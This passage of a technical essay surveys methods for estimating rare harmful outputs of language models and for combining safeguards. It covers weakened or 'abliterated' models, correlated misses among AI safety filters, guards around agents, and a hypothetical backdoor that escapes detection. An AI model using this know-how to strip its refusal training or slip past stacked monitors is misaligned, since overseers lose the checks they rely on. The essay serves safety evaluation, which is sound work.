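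A closer equivalent of the radiation table would list the tail shapes researchers have measured for many models, kinds of traffic and kinds of failure. Schwarzer and Niekum call for such a taxonomy. A developer could then check its own model against the relevant entry, as a manufacturer checks its product with the weak dose. It could also repeat the check after release, since Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecast from live traffic.

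### How far the forecast is from the target

The chatbot's target is one failure in 100 million requests for weapon instructions. Jones and colleagues had at most 100,000 different queries for each substance, so they could check their forecasts only down to queries as rare as about one in 100,000. That is three orders of magnitude short of the chatbot's target and eight short of the target of one in 10 trillion per use.

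A developer could start from 100,000 test requests instead of 1,000 and extrapolate by a factor of 1,000, about as far as the experiments did, to reach 100 million. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to deployments too large to test. But extrapolating by the same factor does not guarantee a similar error, because each further order of magnitude can bring in new kinds of query. If one request in a million used the cipher, a test of 100,000 would miss it 90 percent of the time. If the cipher worked half the time, it would produce one failure in every 2 million requests, 50 times the target rate.

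Checking the forecast at that depth would take hundreds of millions of queries, which is the kind of test the forecast was meant to replace. The review *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) calls evaluating such extrapolations "extremely difficult in practice" and recommends relying mainly on theoretical analysis of new models.

The forecast also has no margin of error. A 95 percent upper confidence bound should be too low at most 5 percent of the time, but these forecasts of the worst query were too low 34 percent of the time, even within the tested range. A developer would have to add a safety margin, and the experiments can show how large it should be only for rates down to about one in 100,000.

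The method is better suited to rejecting a claim than to supporting one. In the worked example, 1,000 test requests with one answer each would almost certainly produce no failures and, by the rule of three, rule out only failure rates above about one in 330. The forecast from the same requests is a failure rate of one in 750,000, about 130 times the target. Most of that estimate comes from requests with a rarity between one in 1,000 and one in a million, so the developer could test part of it by collecting more requests before release.

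## Estimating the probability of outputs too rare to sample

Forecasts across queries start from each query's elicitation probability, which is hard to measure when it is small. Estimating it with a standard error of 10 percent of its value requires about 100 observed failures. If a request draws a harmful answer once in a million times, observing 100 failures takes about 100 million answers. At one in a billion, it takes 100 billion, as Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*.

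Small probabilities of this kind are common even in models that seem safe. Angell and colleagues gave the 313 StrongREJECT requests to five open models. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with the usual randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent. Qwen2.5 7B also scored 1.6 percent in the first test, but only 64 percent in the second. A test with one answer per request could not have revealed this difference.

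Researchers have developed three kinds of shortcut: sampling from a model that fails more often and correcting for the difference, breaking the path to a failure into more likely stages, and extrapolating from the values inside the model.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws answers from an altered copy of the model, called the proposal, that fails often. Say that the proposal writes an answer y with probability q(y), and that the model under test writes the same answer with probability p(y). Each failure among the draws then counts as p(y)/q(y) of a failure, and the estimate from N draws is

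(1/N) × the sum of p(y)/q(y) over the draws that are failures.

The tester can calculate both probabilities exactly, because a language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) as it writes, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer. The estimate, averaged over many repetitions, equals the true elicitation probability, provided that the proposal could write every failing answer that the model under test could.

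Suppose the chatbot responds to a certain request with a plain recipe one time in 10 million, and a copy with weakened safety training does so half the time. If the weakening raised the probability of every version of the recipe by the same factor, each version has a weight of 10⁻⁷/0.5, or 2 × 10⁻⁷. About 500 of 1,000 draws from the copy will be recipes, so the estimate is 500 × 2 × 10⁻⁷ / 1,000 = 10⁻⁷, with a standard error of about 3 percent. Plain sampling would need 10 billion answers to be as precise.

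Suppose the chatbot also fails in another way. Nine times in 10 million, it refuses and then lists, in usable detail, the steps that the user must never take. The weakened copy hardly ever refuses, so it writes such an answer only about once in a million draws. The true elicitation probability is now one in a million. But 999 out of 1,000 tests of this size will contain none of these answers and will estimate one in 10 million, plus or minus 3 percent. The remaining test will contain one, with a weight of 0.9, and overestimate the probability 900-fold. The average over all the tests is correct, but a developer who runs only one will almost certainly get an estimate about ten times too low.

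Yang and colleagues give a formula that shows what went wrong:

(standard error / true probability)² = (1 − r + D) / (r × N).

Here r is the share of draws that fail, and D measures how unevenly the proposal boosts different failures. D is zero if the proposal multiplies all their probabilities by the same factor. In the example, the missed answers make D about 400,000, and the true standard error is 28 times the probability being estimated. But a tester who estimates D from the draws will usually get zero, because all the sampled failures have the same weight. Yang and colleagues warn that uniform weights in a sample cannot prove that the proposal covers every kind of failure.

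Angell and colleagues create their proposals by steering the model. They record its internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, take the average difference as the direction associated with refusing, and partly remove that direction while the model writes. Stronger steering produces more failures, but they are less like the ones the original model would produce. To keep the proposal close to the original model, the researchers blend the token probabilities of the steered and original models, or switch back to the original after the first few tokens.

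With this method, they matched estimates from 10,000 ordinary answers using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. For a probability of around one in 10,000, they needed 500. They also measured flattery and invented facts in answers to harmless questions, and there the method helped most when the behaviour was rare. But 10,000 ordinary answers are too few to confirm an estimate much below one in 10,000. The estimate of just under one in a million for Phi-4's advice on spreading xenophobia is well below that, as is another Phi-4 estimate of five in a trillion.

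In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) multiply the probability of each text by e^(−λφ), where φ is a score for the text and λ sets how strongly the sampling favours high or low scores. To sample from this tilted distribution, they repeatedly cut a text at a random point, have the unaltered model rewrite the rest, and accept or reject the change by a fixed rule. They then combine the results for several values of λ.

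They tested the method on TinyStories-8M, a model that writes children's stories, by estimating how often it writes one that is very hard to read. There is no independent check on the smallest of these estimates. When Yang and colleagues tried the method on events with known probabilities, it was accurate for moderately rare events but found no examples of any event rarer than about one in 100,000.

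### Iterative unalignment

Angell and colleagues need examples of a failure to build and tune their proposal, and a developer may have none. Yang and colleagues avoid this by training the proposal with a substitute signal. In each of 300 rounds, the current proposal writes 128 texts, and training adjusts its weights to increase the average of

S − λR.

S tends to rise as the failure becomes more likely, and R measures how far the proposal's token probabilities have moved from the original's. The method raises λ when the importance weights in a batch become too uneven and lowers it when they are even enough.

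Suppose the failure is that an agent gains extra permissions and then deletes important data. S could reward issuing a delete command, since the failure requires one. This would also favour many harmless attempts by agents without the permissions, but those would only waste draws. It would be much worse if S did not cover one way of deleting data, because the proposal might then hardly ever use it, and the estimate would be too low.

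Yang and colleagues tested the method on 319 events. Most were the appearance of a particular token in a continuation of "Once upon a time", chosen because the true probability is easy to find. A model assigns the token a probability at every step of writing an ordinary story. Adding up these probabilities until the token appears gives an unbiased estimate, even from stories where it never appears. For the rarest events, with probabilities of about one in a billion, this estimate was within about 1 percent of the true probability.

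On GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model with about 120 million weights, the method needed about 1,100 draws to bring 95 percent of estimates within a factor of ten of the truth, while plain sampling needed 92 million. This test used 50-token stories and tokens with a probability between one in 100 million and one in 10 million. Counting the training of the proposal, the method was about 950 times as efficient as plain sampling. On Google's Gemma 2, with 2.6 billion weights, it needed about 1,400 draws for ten-token stories, compared with 135 million for plain sampling.

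The reductions were much smaller when an event required three tokens in any order, at most 196-fold in draws and 11-fold with training included. For events more common than about one in 10,000, plain sampling was more efficient. For one token with a probability near one in 10 billion, the estimates were widely scattered and mostly too low. Yet this token showed the greatest improvement over plain sampling in mean squared error, the usual measure, because an estimate a thousand times too low scores hardly worse on it than one ten times too low. Yang and colleagues therefore measure errors on a log scale.

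These are the largest savings that anyone has confirmed at such low probabilities, but the test was favourable because S was the log-probability of the token that defined the event. No equally direct signal exists for a working weapon recipe, which a model can phrase in many ways.

### Splitting a rare event into stages

Splitting requires a score s that rises as a failure gets closer, and a series of thresholds L₁, L₂ and so on up to L_K, which is the failure itself. The probability of failure is then

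P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂, given s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ L_K, given s ≥ L_(K−1)).

If each of nine stages has a probability of one in ten, the product is one in a billion. A tester could start with 1,000 samples, keep the 100 or so that pass the first threshold, copy and vary them until there are 1,000 again, and repeat this for each stage. If the samples at each stage were independent, these 9,000 samples would give a standard error of about 28 percent. Plain sampling would need about 12 billion samples for the same precision.

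Each stage resembles one log of a kill curve. A manufacturer of sterile goods measures the first few logs and assumes the rest, but here the tester measures all nine. The danger is that the survivors of an early stage may all take the same path towards failure. The tester will probably have discarded any other path that looks unpromising until the last moment.

Text has no obvious halfway point between a refusal and a recipe, so *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) groups unfinished answers by the model's internal activity, which can indicate where an answer is heading before the words do. Suppose that 98 of 100 unfinished answers have begun with a refusal and two have begun to comply. The method continues 50 answers from each group, giving each answer from the large group a weight of 0.98/50 and each answer from the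 small group a weight of 0.02/50, or 0.0004. If five answers from the small group and none from the large group end in a working recipe, the estimated probability of a recipe is 5 × 0.0004, or 0.2 percent. Every token comes from the original model, so the estimate is unbiased however the tester forms the groups.

The method is still imprecise when the groups are poorly chosen. Liu and colleagues used it to estimate how often TinyStories-33M writes toxic stories, with 14,336 samples for each estimate. The best versions were about twice as efficient as plain sampling. Grouping only by the toxicity of the unfinished story was less efficient than plain sampling, and with random groups, 91 percent of runs found no toxic story.

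The best versions' estimates, averaged over many runs, came within 1 to 4 percent of a reference value of 1.24 in 100,000. Such close agreement must be partly luck, because the reference value rests on about 13 toxic stories among a million, which gives it a standard error of about 28 percent. The results of single runs also varied by more than the value itself.

A more informative test changed the definition of failure. The researchers set up several methods to estimate the probability of very toxic stories, then reused the same samples for a looser definition that included milder ones. This raised the true probability from 4.4 to 29 in 100,000. Most weighted ensemble estimates were within 2 percent of the true value, and the worst was 14 percent off. Two methods that rely on a proposal, including the one from Angell and colleagues, gave estimates about 60 percent too low. Their proposals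 concentrated on the most toxic stories and seldom produced the milder ones, so the estimates undercounted that kind of failure.

### Extrapolating from a model's internal values

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton studied a simpler version of the problem. They gave tiny models random prompts, had each model choose its most likely next token, and asked how often it would choose a particular rare token. They ran 4.3 billion prompts to find the true frequencies.

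One method uses activations, the numbers a model computes on the way to its output. It records the final set of activations for many prompts and splits each set into a part that makes the target token more likely and a remainder. It then pairs every such part with every remainder, so 10,000 real prompts give 100 million synthetic cases. Some of these may produce the token even if no real prompt did. The method wrongly treats the two parts as independent.

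*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found that this pairing method overestimates the rarest probabilities. Parulekar and Liu also tested Wu and Hilton's importance sampling, which searches for prompts that produce the token, and found that it often gave an estimate of zero. According to Pernice and Aranguri, importance sampling had performed best in the 2024 study. The findings may differ because Wu and Hilton used the true probabilities to adjust each method's results before scoring them, which a developer could not do.

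Parulekar and Liu's own method applies splitting to activations. It scores each activation by the target token's margin over the strongest other token. At each stage, it varies the surviving activations while keeping them plausible under a distribution fitted to real ones. They tested it on models with one, two and four layers, for tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Its estimates were less biased than the pairing method's but more scattered.

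When the scoring penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, splitting scored best on two of the three models and roughly tied on the third. When it penalised underestimates more heavily, the pairing method scored best because it tends to overestimate. Someone assessing catastrophic risk would probably prefer overestimates to underestimates. Both methods can count activations that no real text would produce. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not as certified bounds.

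### Weakening safety training as a sub-lethal dose

Developers usually have less safe versions of a model, such as those from before safety training. Pernice and Aranguri use one to extrapolate, without any reweighting. They took Qwen 3 4B and an "abliterated" copy, from which someone had removed the direction associated with refusing. At each token, they blended the scores that the two models gave to every possible next token:

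blended score = α × original score + (1 − α) × weakened score.

The blend is the weakened model when α is 0 and the original when α is 1. Harmful answers become rarer as α rises, and once their frequency is below 50 percent, its logarithm falls roughly in a straight line. Pernice and Aranguri measure the frequency at values of α where harmful answers are common enough to count, then extend the line to α = 1.

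This closely resembles testing a sterile product at a sub-lethal dose, with α as the dose, and a resistant minority can make the estimate too low in the same way. Suppose harmful answers make up 10 percent of all answers at α = 0.5, 1 percent at 0.6 and 0.1 percent at 0.7, so the line gives one in a million at α = 1. If there were also a kind of failure that blending does not affect, and it occurred one time in 10,000, it would raise the measurement at 0.7 only to 0.11 percent, but the actual rate at α = 1 would be about a hundred times the estimate.

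Pernice and Aranguri tested the method on 200 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. They kept those that produced no harmful answer in 100 tries, then tried to identify which of these would produce at least one in 100,000 tries. Their method matched plain sampling with up to 30 times fewer answers. But that reduction is for ranking requests, and a method can rank them perfectly even if all its estimates are ten times too low. Their method also beat importance sampling, but only a version that sampled from the fully weakened model, without the adjustments that Angell and colleagues use to stay close to the original.

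Importance sampling can use the same weakened models without assuming a straight line. When the weakened model writes a recipe, the tester can run that text through the original model and calculate exactly how likely the original was to write it. For failures that appear among the draws, the tester can then use reweighting to calculate how much rarer each one is in the original model. A microbiologist cannot do this for a spore. A spore that survives a weak dose might have a one in ten or a one in a million chance of surviving the full dose, and the microbiologist can estimate that chance only by assuming a kill curve.

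Sterilization also has an advantage, because a spore that would survive the full cycle must still be alive halfway through. Testing with a weaker dose therefore doesn't miss the toughest organisms, although a small sample can. Testing a weakened model can miss failures of the original, as with the chatbot that refuses and then lists the forbidden steps. The tester can limit the problem by taking half the draws from the original model, which ensures that no weight exceeds 2. But a kind of failure that the weakened model never produces can appear only in that half, and by the rule of three, 1,000 answers from the original model without a failure rule out only rates above 3 in 1,000.

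### How far anyone has checked the estimates

| Study | Model | Rarest probability checked | Saving over plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | One to four layers | 1 in a billion | No overall figure |
| Angell and colleagues | Five open models, including Llama 3.1 8B | About 1 in 10,000 | 10 to 20 times |
| Dorman and colleagues | TinyStories-8M | No independent check of the rarest | No overall figure |
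| Pernice and Aranguri | Qwen 3 4B | About 1 in 100,000 | Up to 30 times, for ranking requests |
| Parulekar and Liu | One to four layers | 1 in a billion | No overall figure |
| Yang and colleagues | GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 | 1 in a billion | Over 800 times, with training, below 1 in 10 million on GPT-2 Small |
| Liu and colleagues | TinyStories-33M | About 1 in 100,000 | About 2 times |

The checks at one in a billion all test whether particular tokens appear. Some of these are rough, because 4.3 billion prompts contain only about four examples of an event that rare, which gives a standard error of 48 percent. For harmful or toxic answers, the lowest rate checked is about one in 100,000, which is 1,000 times the chatbot's target of one in 100 million.

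Liu and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on harmful requests. For Llama, the reference rates in three categories of request were between 0.25 and 3.8 percent. Their method's average estimates were off by 14 to 26 percent, compared with 31 to 129 percent for the steering method. These models are closer to what developers release, but plain sampling can measure rates that high without much difficulty.

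### When the judge makes more mistakes than the model

All these methods need a rule that decides whether an answer is a failure. For a single token this is trivial, but for a weapon recipe it requires a judge, usually another language model. If the judge recognises a share s of the failures and wrongly flags a share f of the harmless answers, the methods estimate

s × μ + f × (1 − μ),

where μ is the true elicitation probability. With a target of one in 100 million, even a judge that wrongly flags only one harmless answer in a million would make the model look a hundred times too dangerous.

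Reweighting makes the judge's false alarms easy to spot. In the earlier example, the chatbot almost always refuses and the weakened copy refuses half the time, so each sampled refusal has a weight of about 2. If the judge flags one of them by mistake, that adds 2/1,000 to the estimate, which is 20,000 times the true probability of a plain recipe. People could catch such mistakes by reading the flagged answers with the largest weights.

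Missed failures are more dangerous. As in ordinary testing, the result leaves out any kind of failure the judge cannot recognise, and drawing more samples will not correct this. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges make mistakes and that a capable, misaligned model might cause harm a judge cannot detect, but they do not measure how often their own judge is wrong.

Pernice and Aranguri used GPT-5.4-mini as their judge and counted a request as risky if it produced even one harmful answer in 100,000. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 100,000, it would classify 63 percent of perfectly safe requests as risky. Testing the judge raises the same sampling problem, because showing that it wrongly flags fewer than one in 100 million harmless answers takes 300 million answers known to be harmless.

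### From one prompt to real use

Most of these methods estimate the probability of failure for one fixed prompt. Wu and Hilton, and Parulekar and Liu, average over many prompts, but those prompts are strings of random tokens. To get the failure rate in deployment, a developer has to repeat the estimate for many realistic queries and then forecast how often the model will fail on queries that the test did not contain. Angell and colleagues' rewordings show that the result for one query is a poor guide to the result for another.

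Longer answers are also harder for importance sampling, because each weight is a product of one ratio per token. Suppose the natural logarithm of each ratio typically varies by 0.1, independently of the others. The weights would then typically vary by a factor of 2 over the 50 tokens of Yang and colleagues' longest stories, about 24 over a 1,000-token recipe, and about 50 trillion over an agent's run of 100,000 tokens. In that last case, a few draws would determine the whole estimate. Switching back to the original model early helps, because every later ratio is then 1, but the original model has to be likely to produce the failure from that point on.

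Conversations are harder to test because the tester also needs a model of how users reply. Angell and colleagues propose simulating the user but have not tested this. Reweighting requires the token probabilities of both models, and steering or retraining a model requires its weights, so outside assessors depend on the developer for access.

### Estimating without sampling

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical research on AI alignment and was behind Wu and Hilton's study, is trying to calculate such probabilities from a network's weights, without running it on samples. This is easy in the simplest case. If a network multiplies each of 100 independent standard normal inputs by a weight of 0.1 and adds the results, the sum also follows a standard normal distribution, so the chance that it exceeds 6 is about one in a billion.

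Later layers are harder because a network applies nonlinear functions between its sums, so the values are no longer normally distributed. ARC's latest work, *Estimating the Expected Output of Wide Random MLPs More Efficiently than Sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), addresses this problem in multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the simplest kind of deep network. As Parulekar and Liu describe it, the method tracks cumulants, which describe the shape of a distribution, starting with its mean, variance and skewness, and calculates how each layer changes them. It can be more accurate than sampling for the same amount of computation, including for rare events.

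If this worked on a language model, it could give a process argument a reason, based on the model's own structure, to expect failures to be as rare as claimed. A fitted curve doesn't provide such a reason. But the results so far are for networks with random weights and inputs from a known distribution, and training gives a language model structure that random weights lack.

A rare fault might hardly affect the cumulants. Suppose a value inside a network follows a standard normal distribution, except that one time in 100 million a backdoor sets it to 10. The backdoor changes the variance by only about one part in a million, but it raises the chance that the value exceeds 9 from about one in 10¹⁹ to one in 100 million. A calculation that tracked only the mean and variance would miss the backdoor almost completely, so the method would have to represent the backdoor's mechanism explicitly.

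## Combining the effects of several safeguards

The chatbot needs safeguards that lower its failure rate by 7 logs, whereas OpenAI's anti-scheming training achieved 1.5. A developer will probably have to combine several, perhaps getting 3 logs from safety training, 2 from a filter that reads requests and 2 from a filter that reads answers. The chance that a request gets past all three is

P(training fails) × P(request filter misses, given that training failed) × P(answer filter misses, given that both others failed).

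Testing each safeguard alone on a fresh set of requests gives a developer the first factor but not the other two. The logs add up to 7 only if each filter, when applied to requests that got past the earlier safeguards, stops the same share as it did when tested alone.

### Gentle heat after aseptic filling

Drug manufacturers combine safeguards when a product cannot withstand a full sterilization cycle. They fill the containers aseptically, then heat the sealed containers as much as the drug will tolerate. Lambert and colleagues reproduce an example from ISO/TS 19930, the risk-assessment guidance for delicate products. In the example, a trial run of the filling line shows that one unit in 10,000 is contaminated. The manufacturer then heats every unit at 115 °C for 15 minutes, which must reduce the contamination rate by a further factor of 100, to one in a million.

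By the usual conversion, that is equivalent to 3.7 minutes at 121.1 °C. If a contaminated unit holds one spore with a D-value of 1.5 minutes, the heat achieves a 2.5-log reduction, and about one unit in 2.8 million stays contaminated. With a D-value of 4 minutes, the reduction is only 0.9 logs, and one unit in 83,000 stays contaminated. The example therefore assumes that whatever gets in during filling is less resistant to heat than the standard reference organism.

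The guidance suggests checking this by growing the microbes from contaminated trial units and measuring their resistance. But a trial of 30,000 units would yield only about three contaminated units. Even if heat easily killed the microbes in all three, at 95 percent confidence up to 63 percent of contaminated units could still contain resistant microbes.

The two safeguards can also share a cause of failure. A microbe that survived the steam sterilisation of the empty vial will probably survive the gentler heat too. In its *Guideline on the sterilisation of the medicinal product* (2019), the European Medicines Agency (EMA) asks manufacturers to characterise the heat resistance of the microbes present before filtration, and says that the heat treatment must not be used to make up for poor aseptic practice.

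Agalloco and Akers (2015), in *Achieving Balance in Sterile Product Manufacturing*, would allow much milder treatments, at 70 to 80 °C. They point out that heat well below normal sterilization temperatures kills the organisms that cause more than 99 percent of infectious diseases. That is a good argument about patient safety, but it does not support a claim of 2 extra logs of sterility. If one contaminated vial in 50 held spores that survived the heat, the treatment could not achieve more than 1.7 logs, however long it lasted.

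Manufacturers of drugs grown in animal cells must show that their purification steps would remove viruses, so they routinely add up the log reductions from each step. They generally test each step by adding fresh virus just before it, which measures the effect on typical virus rather than on virus that survived earlier steps. The viral safety guideline ICH Q5A(R2) warns that virus escaping one step may be more resistant to the next. For example, clumped particles may withstand both heat and a range of chemicals.

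The guideline recommends two steps that work differently. Clumping makes particles harder to inactivate but can make them easier to remove physically, so a filter may remove particles that a chemical failed to inactivate. The guideline also warns that adding the reductions from similar steps may overstate the total, and it excludes any step that achieves less than a 1 log (tenfold) reduction unless the manufacturer can justify counting it.

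### Three checks with a shared weakness

Suppose three automatic checks screen every answer from a chatbot, and each misses 1 percent of the harmful ones. If their misses are independent, all three miss one harmful answer in a million.

Now suppose that 1 percent of harmful answers are hard to recognise and each check misses half of those. Each check still misses 1 percent overall if it misses about 0.5 percent of the easy ones. Even if the checks err independently on each hard answer, the chance that all three miss a harmful answer is

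0.01 × 0.5³ + 0.99 × 0.00505³ = 0.00125,

or 1.25 in 1,000. That is 1,250 times the figure for independent checks, and nearly all of it comes from the hard answers.

| Number of checks | Missed by all, if independent | Missed by all, with 1 percent hard answers | Logs gained from the last check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 400 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 1 in a million | 1 in 800 | 0.3 |
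| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,600 | 0.3 |

The same arithmetic applies to a kill curve, which flattens when a minority is resistant. Each check corresponds to another dose. Reaching a failure rate of one in a million would take 14 checks.

A developer could discover a weakness this large with a fairly small test. Of 10,000 harmful answers, about 100 would get past the first check, and the second would miss about 25 of those instead of the 1 expected if the checks were independent. A rarer weakness is much harder to find. If every check always missed the same one harmful answer in 100,000, about 110 out of a million harmful answers would get past two checks instead of 100, a difference that could easily be chance. Yet three checks together would miss 11 in a million instead of the claimed 1.

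Measuring each check on the answers that got past the others avoids assuming independence, but it doesn't reduce the amount of testing. By the rule of three, we need 300 answers that have already got past two checks to show that the third misses at most 1 percent of what reaches it. Collecting those 300 takes about 3 million harmful answers, the same number needed to test all three checks together. The splitting method from the previous section could reduce this number, though it might miss some kinds of answer.

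### Twenty-seven programs for one job

Software engineers have tried to gain reliability this way with N-version programming, in which separately written programs vote. Butler and Finelli considered this method for flight software. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such programs fail independently.

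Researchers had students at two American universities write 27 programs that decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They told the students not to discuss the work with each other and required each program to pass 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and checked the results against those of a trusted program.

The programs were good individually. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But on 1,255 tests at least two programs failed together, whereas independent failures would have produced about 126 such tests. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. Averaging the published counts over every possible pair and trio of programs gives these rates:

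| Programs failing on the same test | Observed | If independent | Logs gained from the last program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,400 | 1 in 1,400 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 1 in 77,000 | 1 in 2.7 million | 1.7 |
| 3 | 1 in 910,000 | 1 in 6 billion | 1.1 |

The extra programs helped, but much less than multiplication predicts. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, several students had to work out whether three points lie on a straight line, which is true if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the same case. This made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

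Knight and Leveson suggest that the programs share faults because some parts of a problem are harder, or because testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones. If the second explanation is right, careful testing makes the remaining failures more dependent on each other. A shared education does not seem to explain the pattern, since the shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed all involved programs from both universities.

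Supporters of N-version programming disputed the study, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused some of them of describing it inaccurately. The original paper covered one small application and concluded only that the method may be less reliable than the theory of independence predicts. *Modelling software design diversity*, a later review by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, finds clear evidence that separate versions improve reliability, but no agreement on how much.

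Cost used to limit N-version programming. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), language models have made programs so much cheaper to write that people are again experimenting with writing many versions of a program from one specification. If the same model writes all of them, its recurring mistakes may be another common cause of failure.

### Unequal difficulty is enough to cause dependence

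Programs can fail together even if their programmers share no training, tools or ideas. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) imagine choosing programmers at random from everyone who could do the job. For each input x, θ(x) is the share of those programmers whose program would fail on x. The average of θ over the inputs met in use is p, the failure rate of a typical program.

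On any one input, two randomly chosen programs both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging this over all inputs gives

chance that both fail = p² + variance of θ.

If two programs failed independently, the probability that both fail on an input would be p². The actual probability is p² plus the variance in difficulty across inputs, so they fail independently only if every input that can occur is equally hard. In the example with the three checks, p² is 1 in 10,000 and the variance is about 24 in 10,000, so two checks both miss one harmful answer in 400.

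The formula assumes that both programs come from the same population. Littlewood and Miller extended it to different development methods in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, and found that diverse methods make simultaneous failure less likely. When different inputs are hard for the two methods, a covariance replaces the variance, and it can be zero or negative. If each of the three checks had its own separate 1 percent of hard answers, all three would miss only about one in 2 million, slightly fewer than if they failed independently.

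A developer would therefore gain more from safeguards that fail on different inputs than from several good safeguards of the same type. But a plausible argument that two safeguards differ does not show how large the covariance between their failures is. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli considered the arguments for independence too weak to treat it as an axiom.

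### Language models often make the same mistakes

A filter that has to understand an answer is usually another language model, so its value depends on whether different models tend to fail on the same inputs. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 349 models on one set of benchmark results, 71 on another, and 20 on a résumé-rating task. On the benchmarks, it measured how often two models chose the same answer when both were wrong.

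Models often gave the same wrong answers, especially if they had features in common. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors. Replacing two mediocre filters with two excellent ones could therefore lower each filter's miss rate but make their misses more correlated.

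*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) shows that a large group of models can add little. When models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model.

A safety system might raise an alarm if any one of its checks detects a problem, which is a more favourable rule than a majority vote. The corresponding failure rate here is the 1.6 percent of questions that all 15 models got wrong. The best model was wrong on 9.5 percent, so the other 14 together reduced the failure rate by only another 0.8 logs. If the errors had been independent, even 15 models that were each wrong 40 percent of the time would all have failed on only about one question in a million.

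The evidence from smaller samples is less certain. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions, and all four were wrong on six of them. GPT-4.1 and the Claude models also tended to choose the same wrong option, with high confidence. But the analysis covered only 12 shared wrong answers, and the tendency was not statistically significant. Flaws in the questions could also explain some of the agreement.

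Exam questions are only a rough guide to safety filters, because a yes-or-no filter can be wrong about a harmful answer in only one way. Two filters that are both wrong have therefore made the same error, so the relevant measure is how often both are wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that also captures how often both models are wrong. It takes the comparisons in which at least one of two models is wrong, finds the share in which both give the same wrong answer, and compares that with the share expected if the models' errors were independent.

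For two filters that miss shares a and b of harmful answers, the prediction simplifies to

ab / (a + b − ab).

If two filters each miss 1 percent of the answers they should catch, and their misses are independent, both will miss about 0.5 percent of the answers missed by at least one. In the example with the hard answers, that share is about 14 percent. An assessor could ask developers to report the share expected under independence and the actual share for every pair of filters.

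### A simple guard around an AI component

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, propose relying less on AI components. Engineers normally require a near-complete understanding of any component on which safety depends, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for AI. They would surround the AI with simpler systems, called guards, that block unsafe behaviour. A guard may use some AI if a simpler guard monitors it, but the innermost protection should be conventional software that engineers can specify and verify.

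If an AI agent pays a company's bills, a short program could block every payment above $10,000 and every payment to an account that is not on an approved list. The program checks only the amount and the account, not the reason for the payment, so an invoice that causes the agent to make a mistake need not cause the program to fail too.

Such a guard also makes the problem of dependence easier. Littlewood and Rushby, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (2012), considered a pair of systems in which one is simple enough that it may contain no faults at all. Let p be the failure rate of the AI component and q the probability that the guard contains a fault. A guard without faults works on hard inputs as well as easy ones, and whether it has a fault does not change from one input to the next. The chance that both fail on an input is therefore at most

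p × q.

The assessor does not have to estimate how often the guard and the AI component fail on the same input, but must assume that a faulty guard is not evidence of a worse AI component. This assumption might be false if the same team built both and misunderstood the same danger.

If the agent attempts a catastrophic payment once in 10,000 uses and the guard has a 1 percent chance of containing a fault, multiplying the two gives one in a million, but this figure averages two very different situations. There is a 99 percent chance that the guard works every time, and a 1 percent chance that it has a fault and may fail to stop any of the agent's catastrophic payments. In the second situation, 10 million uses could result in a thousand catastrophes.

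The chance of at least one catastrophe in the year is then up to about 1 percent, ten times the limit of 1 in 1,000 used earlier for the chatbot. Making the agent ten times safer would hardly lower this chance, because a faulty guard could still let through a hundred catastrophic payments. The developer would need better evidence that the guard has no faults.

Bloomfield and Rushby explain how verification and testing can together supply that evidence. If engineers know nothing else about a system, n hours without a failure give it only about an even chance of surviving another n. If they are already 95 percent confident that it has no faults, the same record supports roughly 10n further hours. They could then test for 10,000 hours to support the first 100,000 hours of use, and use the experience from those hours to extend the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that this approach may not work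 for systems with AI components, because traditional assurance cannot provide the initial confidence.

A guard also needs a rule that covers the harm. Bloomfield and Rushby call identifying the assumptions about a system's environment one of the hardest and most error-prone parts of engineering. A guard that follows its specification can still permit a harm the specification left out. For example, if the approved list contains a fraudulent supplier, the guard will let the agent pay it.

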